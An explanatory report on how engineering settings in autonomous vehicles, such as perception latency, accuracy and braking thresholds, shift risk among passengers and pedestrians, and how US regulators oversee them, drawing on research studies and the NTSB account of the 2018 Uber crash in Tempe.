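# Engineering trade-offs in autonomous vehicles, and how regulators can weigh safety, efficiency and equity

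## What does an autonomous vehicle decide, and who regulates it?

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a road vehicle that can do all the driving itself, at least in some conditions, with no person watching the road. US regulators call the hardware and software that do this an automated driving system (ADS). The best-known AVs are robotaxis, which passengers hail by phone and which arrive with the driver's seat empty. Developers hope AVs will prevent many of the crashes that human drivers cause. *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, gives an estimate of 39,345 US traffic deaths in 2024. Developers also hope to offer transport to people who cannot drive because of age or disability. Safety advocates mostly accept that these benefits are possible, but want more testing before anyone counts on them.

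Much of the dispute concerns settings that look purely technical. Engineers decide how long the computer may work before the car must act, how much room the car leaves around a cyclist, and which streets it serves. Each choice shifts risk, time or money from some people to others. Cooper and Levy (2022) argued in *Fast or Accurate?* that policymakers cannot regulate AVs well until such choices are legible, meaning that outsiders can see the choices and their effects well enough to judge them. It is still unclear how far this can be achieved and whether it would be enough.

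### A figure at the kerb

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 25 miles an hour along a city street at dusk. Thirty metres ahead, a person in a dark coat stands at the kerb between two parked vans, facing the road. The person may be waiting for a friend or about to cross. The automated driving system (ADS) processes the scene in five stages, which it repeats many times a second: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control.

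An autonomous vehicle must first sense its surroundings. Cameras capture the colour and detail that software needs to read signs and traffic lights, but their images get worse in low light. Radar times the echoes of radio waves to measure distance and speed, even in darkness, rain or fog, but gives only a blurred outline. Lidar times the reflections of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional map of points, which is much finer than radar's, but it is more expensive and has trouble in heavy rain. A person in a dark coat beside a van is hard for all three to detect, because the coat reflects little light to the camera or lidar and the van's metal returns a far stronger radar echo than the person does. Companies disagree about how many sensors to use, of which kinds, and where to point them. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, combines all three types, while Tesla relies mainly on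 cameras, which makes for a cheaper car.

Perception turns raw measurements into a list of objects. Software labels a shape at the kerb as a pedestrian, determines its position and attaches a confidence score, say 0.7. Software also needs time to reconcile sensors that disagree, as in Cooper and Levy's example of one camera detecting a pedestrian who is not yet in another camera's view. Engineers set how high the score must be before the rest of the system treats the shape as a person. They also set how long the software may spend refining its picture, since a more reliable picture takes longer to produce (the accuracy-speed trade-off).

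Next, software estimates what the person will do over the following few seconds, usually as several possible futures with a probability for each. It might, for example, estimate a 90 per cent chance that the person stays put, an 8 per cent chance that they step out and a 2 per cent chance that they walk off along the pavement. A car that braked for every remote possibility could not drive past people waiting at a bus stop, so engineers choose how improbable a future has to be before the car's plan ignores it.

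Planning software then compares ways of driving the next stretch and picks the one with the lowest score. The score adds up things that engineers want less of. A bare version looks like this:

score = a × collision risk + b × delay + c × harsh braking

Engineers choose the weights a, b and c. If a is large, the car slows down for the figure at the kerb. If they raise b far enough, it holds 25 miles an hour, even though the person, the sensors and the prediction are the same. Real planners have many more terms, plus hard limits such as a minimum gap to any pedestrian. In many newer systems, a neural network learns several of these stages together from recorded driving, so there is no b to look up. Engineers still make the choice through the examples they train on and the behaviour they reward, but it is much harder for an outsider to find.

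Control turns the plan into steering angles and brake pressure. Engineers set how hard the car may brake and how sharply it may turn. A gentle braking limit is more comfortable for passengers, but the car takes longer to stop if a person steps out. Another setting determines whether the car stops where it is, looks for a place to pull over, or sends a question to staff in a remote centre when the software produces no usable plan.

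### Levels of automation, and where the cars run

Many cars with advanced software are not AVs. The industry and the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), classify cars on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving, with warnings or brief help such as automatic emergency braking. A Level 1 system gives continuous help with either steering or speed. Level 2 combines the two, for instance lane centring with adaptive cruise control, and the driver has to keep watching the road. At Level 3, which first reached buyers in 2021, the system drives by itself in limited conditions such as a traffic jam, and the driver must take over when it reaches those limits. A Level 4 system also has limits, but it needs nobody to take over within them. Level 5 would have no limits, and no company sells it.

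An AV therefore begins at Level 3, and the robotaxis now on the road are Level 4. The levels describe who is responsible for which part of the driving, though people often mistake them for a measure of quality. A bad Level 4 system could easily be more dangerous than an attentive person in a Level 2 car.

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and places in which its engineers designed it to drive. A shuttle that circles one campus at ten miles an hour and a taxi that covers a whole city in the rain can both be Level 4, so a regulator learns rather little from the level alone. The ODD is also a setting like the others, perhaps the one with the largest effect on who gets any service, and companies change it often. In late October 2026 Waymo announced nearly 250 more square miles across five of its markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square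 miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). About two weeks later it stopped carrying passengers on freeways anywhere.

At the end of 2026, driverless service is a substantial business in some US cities and absent from the rest, and Waymo runs most of it. Waymo served 14 cities at the start of September, after opening in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Las Vegas followed within two weeks. The company gives more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). State data show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). If the two counts are comparable, about two in three of Waymo's rides happen in California.

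Other operators are much smaller. *Driverless taxis in Los Angeles* (2026), a page on the tracking site Robocab Radar, lists paid driverless rides from Zoox and Motional in Las Vegas and free ones from Zoox in San Francisco, where Tesla's cars still carry an operator. In China, Baidu began selling fully driverless rides in Wuhan and Chongqing in 2022. Waymo planned to start commercial service in London in September 2026 but still had no permit in the middle of that month (Popa, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*, 2026).

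### Safety, efficiency and equity

Arguments about the settings usually concern safety, efficiency and equity. Safety means the risk of death and injury to everyone on or near the road, so a person at the kerb counts as much as a passenger. Efficiency covers travel time, road capacity, cost and energy, but the term means little unless it specifies whose efficiency, because a setting can save the passenger time by raising the operator's costs, or the reverse. Equity concerns how risks, benefits and costs spread among groups of people.

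Suppose engineers add a rule that the car on the street at dusk must slow to 15 miles an hour whenever it passes someone standing at the kerb. The person in the dark coat is then much safer. Under hard braking on a dry road (7 metres per second squared), a car needs about nine metres to stop from 25 miles an hour and about three metres from 15, not counting reaction time.

Covering sixty metres at the lower speed adds about three and a half seconds to the passenger's trip. If each of half a million weekly rides slowed in this way once, passengers would lose about 500 hours a week in total. Drivers stuck behind the robotaxi would also lose time, although they did not choose to ride in one.

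The rule raises an equity concern because it works only when the software has labelled the figure as a person. The Congressional Research Service notes that some safety advocates worry pedestrian detection could underperform in a variety of situations. If confidence scores are lower for children, wheelchair users or people in dark clothes, for example, the car slows for them later or not at all, and they get less of the protection that everyone else gives up time for. The rule also slows cars most on streets where many people stand at the kerb, which are often streets where people walk and wait for buses. An operator trying to limit costs might serve those streets less.

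Some changes avoid this trade-off. A better lidar or a better-trained network could detect the dark coat sooner, making the car both safer and quicker. But the lidar costs money, and engineers still have to pick a threshold after fitting it.

### NHTSA and the states

Roughly speaking, the federal government in the United States regulates the vehicle and the states regulate the driver. This division predates autonomous vehicles.

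NHTSA, part of the Department of Transportation, writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover things like brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts and airbags. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards, and the agency does not approve cars before they go on sale. Cooper and Levy are among those who think this self-certification leaves too much power with the companies.

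Most of the standards assume a human driver with a steering wheel and pedals. A company that wants to leave these out can ask for an exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. By March 2026 NHTSA had granted one such petition, to the delivery company Nuro, and was considering another from Zoox. Most Level 4 cars don't need an exemption because they keep the wheel and pedals.

None of these standards sets general rules for how an ADS should drive, such as how much room to leave a pedestrian or how fast to approach one. NHTSA asked for comments on a framework for ADS safety in 2020 and was still analysing them in March 2026. That month, the Congressional Research Service counted one finished rule on automated vehicles since 2018, which deals with protecting occupants in a crash, and ten unfinished ones. In July 2026 the administration was working on requirements for how AVs behave on the road,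 according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

For now, NHTSA's strongest powers apply after something has gone wrong. Since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. It can also open an investigation, which generally takes 4 to 18 months, and order a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. An AV recall may be only a software update sent over the air. Companies also recall vehicles without an order. Waymo recalled 444 vehicles over a software error in 2024, and Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors later shut down, recalled nearly 1,200 that year to close a federal investigation.

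States license drivers, write and enforce traffic law, inspect vehicles and set the rules for insurance and liability. By February 2026, 43 of them had passed some legislation on automated vehicles. The laws differ a good deal, for instance on whether a company may charge for rides, whether a backup driver must sit in the car, and which permits a company needs. Where a federal safety standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state may not impose a different standard on that aspect. But when the driver is software, licensing the driver and regulating the vehicle start to become the same activity, and Cooper and Levy point out that the old categories overlap.

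A state can influence a car's software through its power over permits, as a recent case in California shows. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident in the city, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Sataua reported. The department set no standard for detecting traffic cones, but the ban lasts until Waymo can show that its vehicles detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles, which in practice means until engineers change the software. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its other markets, including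 Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's regulators have no authority.

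## Why can a car not be both as fast and as accurate as possible?

Before a car can react to something at the kerb, its software has to work out what is there, which takes time. Cooper and Levy trace the difficulty to the many computers in a car. They describe an AV as a distributed system, meaning several machines that share a task and exchange data. Each camera, lidar and radar unit does some of its own computing and records a different part of the street at a slightly different moment. The software has to reconcile these partial views before the car can act on them, and the street keeps changing while it does so.

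In 1985 the computer scientists K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport compared this kind of problem to a group of photographers who want one picture of a sky full of migrating birds. The sky is too wide for a single photograph, so each photographer takes part of it and they join the parts together. They can't all press the shutter at the same instant, and the birds keep moving, so a bird that flies from one frame into the next may appear twice in the finished picture or not at all. If the photographers join the prints slowly and carefully, they can count every bird once, but the flock will have moved by the time they finish.

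Engineers of everyday systems have settled the trade-off between speed and accuracy in different ways. A cash machine takes time to check with the bank's other computers before it pays out, because the balance must be right. A social media site answers at once from a nearby computer and updates the other copies later, so users sometimes see a reply above the comment it answers. Amazon's shopping cart combines the two approaches, accepting an item quickly and leaving the slower, more careful stock check until the customer pays. In all these systems, engineers decide how many computers to consult before answering, and consulting more makes the answer more reliable but slower.

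A cash machine can keep the same balance between speed and accuracy wherever it stands. Cooper and Levy argue that an AV can't, because its surroundings change, and that engineers should adjust the balance to the context. If a car on an empty country road detects what may be a pedestrian in the distance, it has time to keep looking. On a busy city street, an extra half-second of checking could be fatal. Cooper and Levy's main example of software that failed to decide in time what it was detecting is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. In these examples, the time left before the car reaches the hazard seems to matter more than the type of road, since a person close ahead on a country road requires as quick a response as one in town.

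Cooper and Levy use "accuracy" narrowly for what specialists call consistency, meaning that the car's computers agree with one another. But computers can agree and still be wrong, for instance if every camera's software takes the dark coat for part of the van. A companion paper, *Accuracy-Efficiency Trade-Offs and Accountability in Distributed ML Systems* (Cooper, Levy and De Sa, 2021), adds this other source of error. A machine-learning model only approximates the world, so it can misjudge even an up-to-date image, and a larger model that makes fewer mistakes usually takes longer to run. Lost accuracy hardly matters in some uses, such as JPEG files, which discard detail that the eye doesn't miss. For a car, Cooper and colleagues want a guarantee that the answer is correct despite the shortcuts, which existing methods for computing with out-of-date information don't provide.

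### What a delay costs in metres

Latency is the time between a sensor recording something and the vehicle acting on it. Its cost is easy to calculate. Two researchers at the University of Kansas, Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network ...*, use this formula for stopping distance:

d = v²/(2a) + vL

A car moving at speed v with latency L travels vL metres before it starts braking. It then needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, where a is its deceleration.

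At 45 mph (20.1 metres per second), a car braking hard at 7 metres per second squared takes 28.9 metres to stop. A latency of 151 milliseconds before braking adds 3.0 metres, and a latency of 717 milliseconds adds 14.4. Both delays were measured on a real driving model from 2026, the longer one before engineers sped it up and the shorter one after. Suppose a person steps into the road 31.9 metres ahead. The car with the shorter delay just stops in time. The other car, braking equally hard, hits the person at about 28 mph.

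Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while the distance the car travels during latency grows only in proportion to it. Latency therefore makes up a larger share of the total stopping distance at low speeds. At 25 mph, a delay of 717 milliseconds adds 8.0 metres, which nearly doubles the stopping distance.

Liu, Wang and Zhao (2023), in *COLA*, give 700 to 1,500 milliseconds as the typical reaction time of a human driver, and less than 150 as the time that engineers expect of an AV. A car with a latency of 717 milliseconds therefore reacts about as fast as an alert person, but much more slowly than engineers expect.

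A single value of L is also a simplification. Liu and colleagues measured the latency of Apollo, Baidu's published driving software, and found that it rose with the number of vehicles nearby because there was more to compute. The software was therefore slowest on crowded streets, where the car has the most obstacles to avoid. They then ran scenarios in a simulator, increasing the delay in the car's commands until it crashed. When the car was following another vehicle ten metres ahead at 35 km/h, it could tolerate a delay of 411 milliseconds. When a hazard emerged from behind an obstruction 3.9 metres ahead, at 25 km/h, it could tolerate only 160 milliseconds.

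An average latency can hide delays that exceed that limit. The unmodified software in their tests averaged 74 milliseconds, well under 160, but its worst case was 203. This was partly because it finished processing every object in a camera image before passing any of them on, so a car about to collide had to wait for results on distant traffic. Liu and colleagues gave urgent objects priority and made some other changes, which cut the worst case to 124 milliseconds and avoided 93 per cent of the crashes in their Apollo simulations.

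They also point out that the usual figures leave out sensor delay. A lidar that scans ten times a second may take up to a tenth of a second to record a new hazard, before any computing starts. The 151 and 717 milliseconds above cover only the computing, so the real stopping distances would be somewhat longer.

### An accurate answer that arrives late

Researchers used to score perception software mostly on stored images, without accounting for how long the software took. Gog, Kalra and colleagues at Berkeley proposed a measure they called timely accuracy in *Pylot* (2021). It compares the software's answer with the street when the answer arrives, rather than when the camera took the picture.

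Even a perfect detector scores badly on this measure if it is slow. Gog and colleagues simulated a car driving at 20 metres per second with perfect pedestrian detection, and the score fell by half when the detector took 35 milliseconds. The car moves 70 centimetres in that time, so the box that the software draws around a pedestrian no longer fits. The measure is harsh, because a car can still brake for a person whose outline is slightly off, and tracking software can make up some of the gap by predicting people's movements. The effect also depends on driving speed. When Gog and colleagues scored real detectors in the same way, fast but less accurate ones beat slow but more accurate ones at high driving speeds.

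They also tested planning software in a simulated scene where a person hidden by a truck walked into the car's lane 20 metres ahead. Each planner had a fast version, which considered fewer or coarser paths, and a thorough version, which in two cases could take more than half a second. The fast versions avoided the collision more often. Of two planners that both avoided it at the lowest speed, the one that also did so at more of the higher speeds gave a rougher ride, so the choice of planner affects passenger comfort too.

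Hardware has improved a lot since 2021, so the timings in *Pylot* are mainly of historical interest. But engineers have used much of the new computing power to run far larger models, which has brought back the trade-off between speed and accuracy.

### Turning the dial in a simulator

Weng and Yun tested the trade-off directly in May 2026, in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Their car had one camera and one neural network that turned each image straight into steering, throttle and brake commands. The trade-off appeared even though the car had no disagreeing sensors to reconcile, so it does not depend on having many computers with partial views, as Cooper and Levy described.

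Weng and Yun adjusted the image resolution, running the network at full resolution and at three-quarters of the width and height. The smaller image has 56 per cent of the pixels and needs roughly 56 per cent of the computing. Separately, they delayed the car's commands by set amounts. They ran each configuration twelve times, once for every combination of two towns, two routes per town and three levels of traffic.

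With the delay held constant, the car ran many more red lights at the lower resolution, because a traffic light takes up few pixels. It kept to its lane about equally well at both resolutions. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the car finished nearly all its routes and collided in at most a quarter of the runs. Collisions rose sharply at around 150 milliseconds, and at 200 the car finished at most one of twelve runs and collided in at least ten. Weng and Yun call this a cliff, but it probably reflects more than delay alone, because in the runs at 100 milliseconds and above they also made the network issue commands less often as the delay increased.

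They then tried changing the resolution as the car drove. The car used low resolution by default, switched to full resolution within five metres of a traffic light and switched back once it was 15 metres away. They compared this with each fixed resolution, first assuming a faster computer and then a slower one.

| Image resolution | Delay | Runs with a collision (of 12) | Red lights run, all runs |
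|---|---|---|---|
| Low throughout | 50 ms | 2 | 42 |
| Switching | 50 or 100 ms | 0 | 15 |
| Full throughout | 100 ms | 1 | 14 |
| Low throughout | 100 ms | 3 | 43 |
| Switching | 100 or 150 ms | 0 | 17 |
| Full throughout | 150 ms | 7 | 18 |

Switching gave the best overall result with both computers. It did no better than full resolution on red lights, and its advantage came from avoiding collisions. With the quicker computer the collision counts were two, none and one, and chance could easily explain those differences. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the difference between seven and none with the slower computer, although twelve runs in two simulated towns is still a small test.

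The switching rule also benefited from information that a real car might not have, because the simulator gave the software the exact positions of the traffic lights. Weng and Yun reply that a map could provide these positions, which is true, but a map would not show a pedestrian in a dark coat standing between two vans.

### Models that reason before they drive

Many research groups now build driving software on language models. A vision-language-action model takes in video, writes a few words of reasoning about the scene and then produces a path for the car. Developers hope the reasoning will help in rare situations that simpler systems handle badly, but it also takes time.

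The 717 milliseconds in the stopping-distance example is how long Alpamayo 1.5, an open model with ten billion parameters, takes to compute on a powerful workstation graphics card. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cut this to 151 milliseconds. Much of the original delay was unnecessary. The model reprocessed earlier video frames whenever a new one arrived, although about three-quarters of the material was unchanged. It also generated its reasoning one word or word fragment at a time, when a small helper network could draft several for it to check. The team removed both inefficiencies, skipped half of the steps that refine the path and stored the model's numbers less precisely.

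This reduced accuracy only slightly. With six attempts at predicting the next 6.4 seconds of driving, the best strayed from the real car's path by 0.84 metres on average, up from 0.77. With a single attempt, the error fell. In simulation, the collision rate fell from 0.19 to 0.15, while the score for driving in the wrong lane got slightly worse.

So an engineer can sometimes get a faster answer with almost no loss of accuracy. Engineers must give up accuracy for speed only after they have removed the waste. Cooper and Levy worry that manufacturers will blame an unavoidable trade-off for crashes that ordinary bad engineering caused, and the FlashDrive result gives that worry some support.

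The hardware matters at least as much as the software. On Jetson Thor, a smaller computer built for use inside machines, the same improvements reduced the delay from 3,770 milliseconds to 944, in which time a car at 45 mph still travels 19 metres. Engineers can also use some of the saved time to have the model propose six paths for the planner to choose from instead of one, which raises the workstation's delay from 151 milliseconds to 246.

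Weng and Yun's cliff doesn't show that Alpamayo's 151 milliseconds is dangerously slow, because their network issues one immediate command at a time, whereas Alpamayo plans several seconds ahead. A car can keep following the last plan while the model computes the next one, but that plan can't account for a person who steps out after the scene it was based on.

Another approach is to divide the work between a large model and a small one. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*, started from an older system that ran a large language model at every other simulation step and repeated the previous command in between. In their design, the large model processes the navigation instructions and recent video five times a second and stores the result. A network about a twentieth the size of the large model combines that result with the newest camera image to steer the car twenty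 times a second. Because the stored result is always slightly out of date, the team trained the small network on results of varying age.

On 32 short routes in CARLA, the new system completed an average of 94 per cent of the route, up from 37 per cent for the old one. To measure how much fresher commands contributed, the team also ran the new network at the old system's rate. Going from ten commands a second to twenty cut red-light violations by a third. But collisions with other vehicles rose from 3.2 per kilometre in the old system to 11.2 in the new one. The new car got far enough to meet traffic that the old one never reached, but the team doubts that this explains the whole increase and suspects that the training clips contained too little heavy traffic. These results come from simulations, with two runs per system in the main comparison, and the team says they are not evidence of readiness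 for the road.

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested four general-purpose AI models, probably with no special training in driving, by letting them control a real Toyota Corolla on a 127-metre course of cones in a parking lot. The car moved at low speed, with a safety driver ready to brake, and kept following the last command while the model worked out the next one. The median time before a new motion command ranged from 4.9 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 22.2 seconds for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Even with Astra, the car typically moved about four metres between the camera taking an image and the command based on that image taking effect. Astra was the only model to finish the course, on its second attempt, and it took nearly five minutes, while a person would need well under one.

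Delay was only part of the problem, as eight of the eleven attempts ended at the first turn, where the models misjudged which side of a line of cones to drive on. Each model also had just one trial of up to three linked attempts, so the ranking means little. The experiment does show, however, that stopping to think has drawbacks. Fable's car often stood still between commands, and the Corolla's steering took about twice as long to respond from rest as when rolling.

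An earlier version of the team's control software tried to hide the delay from the models. In one run, the car moved 2.4 metres while a model was planning, and the software then rejected a valid turn because the car was no longer where the plan began. The team switched to reporting the age of every image to the models and in the logs.

*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 171 papers, recommends something close to Cooper and Levy's dial. The software should react quickly in routine driving and reason for longer when uncertainty or risk is high. This is sensible, but the software must judge how difficult a scene is before examining it closely, so if a quick look misses a person at the kerb entirely, nothing triggers a slower one.

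### From a setting to a social value

Cooper and Levy argue more broadly that these settings reflect social values. A social media company prefers speed because it keeps people on the site, which brings in revenue, while a bank prefers accuracy because customers have to trust their balances. In an AV, they argue, the same kind of choice affects how the car behaves, and therefore how safe it is and how quickly it travels. They add that governments already weigh better information against time. Courts, for example, set filing deadlines and guarantee speedy trials, although a longer inquiry would sometimes find more of the truth. They therefore think regulators can and should examine these settings, using tools that computer scientists have yet to build.

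The stopping formula gives a stopping distance of 43.3 metres for a car with a latency of 717 milliseconds travelling at 45 mph. A company could accept that distance, which puts people on the road ahead at greater risk. It could limit the car to about 37 mph, so that it stops within the 31.9 metres that the car with the shorter delay needs at 45 mph, but passengers would then lose about 16 seconds a mile. Or it could buy a faster computer and either absorb the cost or pass it on in the fare. The software's latency is the same in the first two cases, so a regulator who knew only the latency could not tell which option the company had chosen.

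Changing the level of detail from place to place also raises a question of equity. Under Weng and Yun's rule, the car examines the street most closely near traffic lights. It looks less closely at people who cross elsewhere, and in many towns the lights are mostly in the centre. Weng and Yun counted lane crossings, collisions and red lights, but did not study who would be at risk.

Speed and accuracy can each serve both safety and efficiency. In the *Pylot* tests, the quick planners were safer because the person was already in the road. Accuracy can make a car more efficient, since a car that recognises a harmless object doesn't have to slow down for it. Cooper and Levy write that AVs need accuracy to be safe and quick decisions to be efficient, but they rightly add in a footnote that the technical trade-off doesn't correspond exactly to the social one. They claim only that the technical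 trade-off may help people reason about the social one.

The two-speed system's fresher commands cut red-light violations but also took the car further into traffic it handled badly. On eight longer routes, the car with this system completed 85 per cent of the distance and the older version completed 13 per cent, yet the older version had the higher overall driving score, mostly because it stood still. A rule requiring companies to prioritise either accuracy or speed could therefore make cars safer in some situations and more dangerous in others.

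## When should a car brake for something that may not be there?

The software in the dusk example estimated an 8 per cent chance that the person at the kerb would step out. Even a fast, accurate system produces estimates like this, so engineers must choose how high the probability has to be before the car brakes hard. Lowering that threshold reduces missed hazards but causes more false alarms, in which the car reacts to a danger that is not there.

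For a single decision, the best threshold follows from two costs. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, C_false the cost of a needless hard stop and C_miss the cost of driving on into a real hazard. A car that brakes pays C_false only if the hazard is not real, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. A car that drives on has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Braking is the cheaper choice when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to:

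p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose that hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as a needless hard stop. The threshold probability for braking hard is then 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. The car should brake hard for the figure at the kerb, whose probability of 8 per cent is about eighty times the threshold, and for almost anyone else standing near the road.

The figure of 1,000 is a value judgement, and the two errors endanger different people. A needless stop endangers passengers and the drivers behind, who usually have seat belts and a steel body to protect them, while a missed hazard endangers the person on foot.

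### Why real cars wait for more than 0.1 per cent

In practice, engineers want far stronger evidence before a car brakes hard, partly because a needless stop can cause a crash. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) describes how this happens in a line of human drivers. Each driver reacts a little after the one in front, so the delays add up, and a driver further back may not stop in time even if the first one does.

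The formula can include this risk. If one needless stop in 100 leads to a rear-end crash, and such a crash is a twentieth as bad as hitting a pedestrian, the crash risk alone puts the threshold at 0.05 per cent. If one stop in ten leads to a crash, as might happen in dense, fast traffic, the threshold rises to 0.5 per cent. The right threshold therefore depends partly on what is behind the car, and a car on an empty road can brake for less likely obstacles.

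Another reason is the number of ambiguous things on a street, such as plastic bags, steam from a manhole or people beside vans. Suppose a robotaxi passes 5,000 of them in a day and its software gives each a 0.2 per cent chance of being a real hazard. Under the formula, the car would brake hard 5,000 times. If the scores were right, about ten of those stops would prevent a disaster, and the other 4,990 would still be justified. But a single car does not come close to killing ten people a day, so the scores must be much too high. Such small probabilities are hard to get right because engineers need an enormous amount of driving data to tell a danger of one in 500 from one in 500,000.

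A car can also ease off the accelerator instead of braking hard. This does little harm if nothing is there, so the threshold for it should be much lower. But gentle slowing also prevents less harm, which the simple formula does not account for. C_miss should be the harm that braking would prevent, which is less than the full harm of the crash if the car is already too close to stop.

### What a car gains and loses by waiting

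The formula also leaves out the option of waiting briefly and looking again. A tenth of a second later, the person at the kerb may have turned away, or a shape that appeared in one scan may be missing from the next. But at 45 mph the car travels two metres in that time.

*Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) illustrates the trade-off between preventing crashes and braking needlessly. It simulated cars that approached crossings where they could not see each other but received warnings by radio. Braking two seconds from a collision avoided every crash, while braking at 1.5 seconds avoided about 99 per cent, with a lower risk of needless braking. The study left the frequency and consequences of needless braking to future work, so it does not show whether avoiding the remaining 1 per cent of crashes justifies braking half a second earlier.

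Engineers can also make the car wait for repeated evidence before braking. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tested a backup system that brakes only after detecting a danger in several consecutive sensor scans. In simulations of a car braking ahead, it missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. For vehicles crossing its path, it braked in about three in four avoidable cases (26,276 of 34,663) and braked needlessly in 1.1 per cent of harmless ones. Its designers accept the missed crossings because they expect the car's main driving software to deal with anything that stays visible for several scans.

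Even a false-alarm rate of 1.1 per cent matters, because harmless crossings are far more common on a street than collisions. If a car met a comparable harmless crossing every ten kilometres, it would brake needlessly about once every 900 kilometres. The international standard ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when a system has no fault but still does the wrong thing. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains the standard's worked example, in which an emergency braking system may brake needlessly no more often than human drivers cause rear-end crashes. If people caused one such crash per million kilometres, the simulated system would brake needlessly more than a thousand times as often as the limit allows.

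That limit is deliberately strict, since most needless stops do not end in a crash. It makes sense for a brake meant to prevent rear-end crashes, because the brake should not cause more of them than it prevents. But if the same limit were applied to a brake that also protects pedestrians, it would restrict false alarms without accounting for the pedestrians a more sensitive brake would save.

### The crash in Tempe

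Engineers at Uber faced this problem when they tested automated cars in Arizona. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system, with a human operator in the driver's seat, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes, used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

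The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. The software never labelled her a pedestrian. It first labelled her a vehicle, then changed the label to "other", meaning an unknown object, when the lidar detected her at 5.2 seconds. The label changed back to vehicle at 4.2 seconds and then switched several times between vehicle and other. It became bicycle at 2.6 seconds, other at 1.5 seconds and bicycle again at 1.2 seconds.

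The changing labels mattered because the software predicted an object's movement from its previous positions and a goal typical of that type of object, such as driving along a lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the previous positions and usually treated the woman as a new object that was standing still. When a label lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane beside the car's, in the same direction as the car. She was in fact walking across that lane towards the car's lane.

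Correct labelling might not have been enough either. Uber's software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk, although it could sometimes predict such a path from the movement of someone it had consistently tracked as a pedestrian. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing this way.

At 1.5 seconds the woman was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the software first registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as one that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or changing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Engineers call this rate of change jerk, and limiting it makes a ride smoother.

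The system responded by holding back the brakes for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres. The delay also gave the operator a chance to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

When the delay ended, the system would have braked hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its braking limits. It could not, so with 0.2 seconds left it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. It had already slowed by a few miles an hour for a planned right turn.

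Uber had some reason to worry about needless braking. In the previous 18 months its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the Uber car. These rear-end crashes show that other drivers had trouble following the cars, though they don't prove that the cars braked needlessly. Uber's decision not to brake when braking could no longer prevent a crash is much harder to defend, because a pedestrian is far more likely to survive being hit at 20 mph than at 39.

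### Braking from 1.2 seconds

A simple calculation, which is illustrative and not an NTSB finding, can separate the effects of the one-second pause from those of the braking limits. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second) and, based on its recorded speeds, was about 22 metres from the point of impact. The calculation assumes that the brakes respond instantly, that the car is not already slowing, and that the woman stays in its path. Most of the results come from the stopping formula, with extra terms for cases where braking builds up gradually.

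| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with Uber's jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | about 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with a jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | about 24 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | about 18 mph |
| 9.0 m/s² (0.92 g) at once | stops about a metre short |

The last row uses the average of 0.92 g, or about 9.0 metres per second squared, that the car achieved in police braking tests on that road. Stopping in 22 metres required about 8.5 metres per second squared, which was more than Uber allowed but less than the car could achieve.

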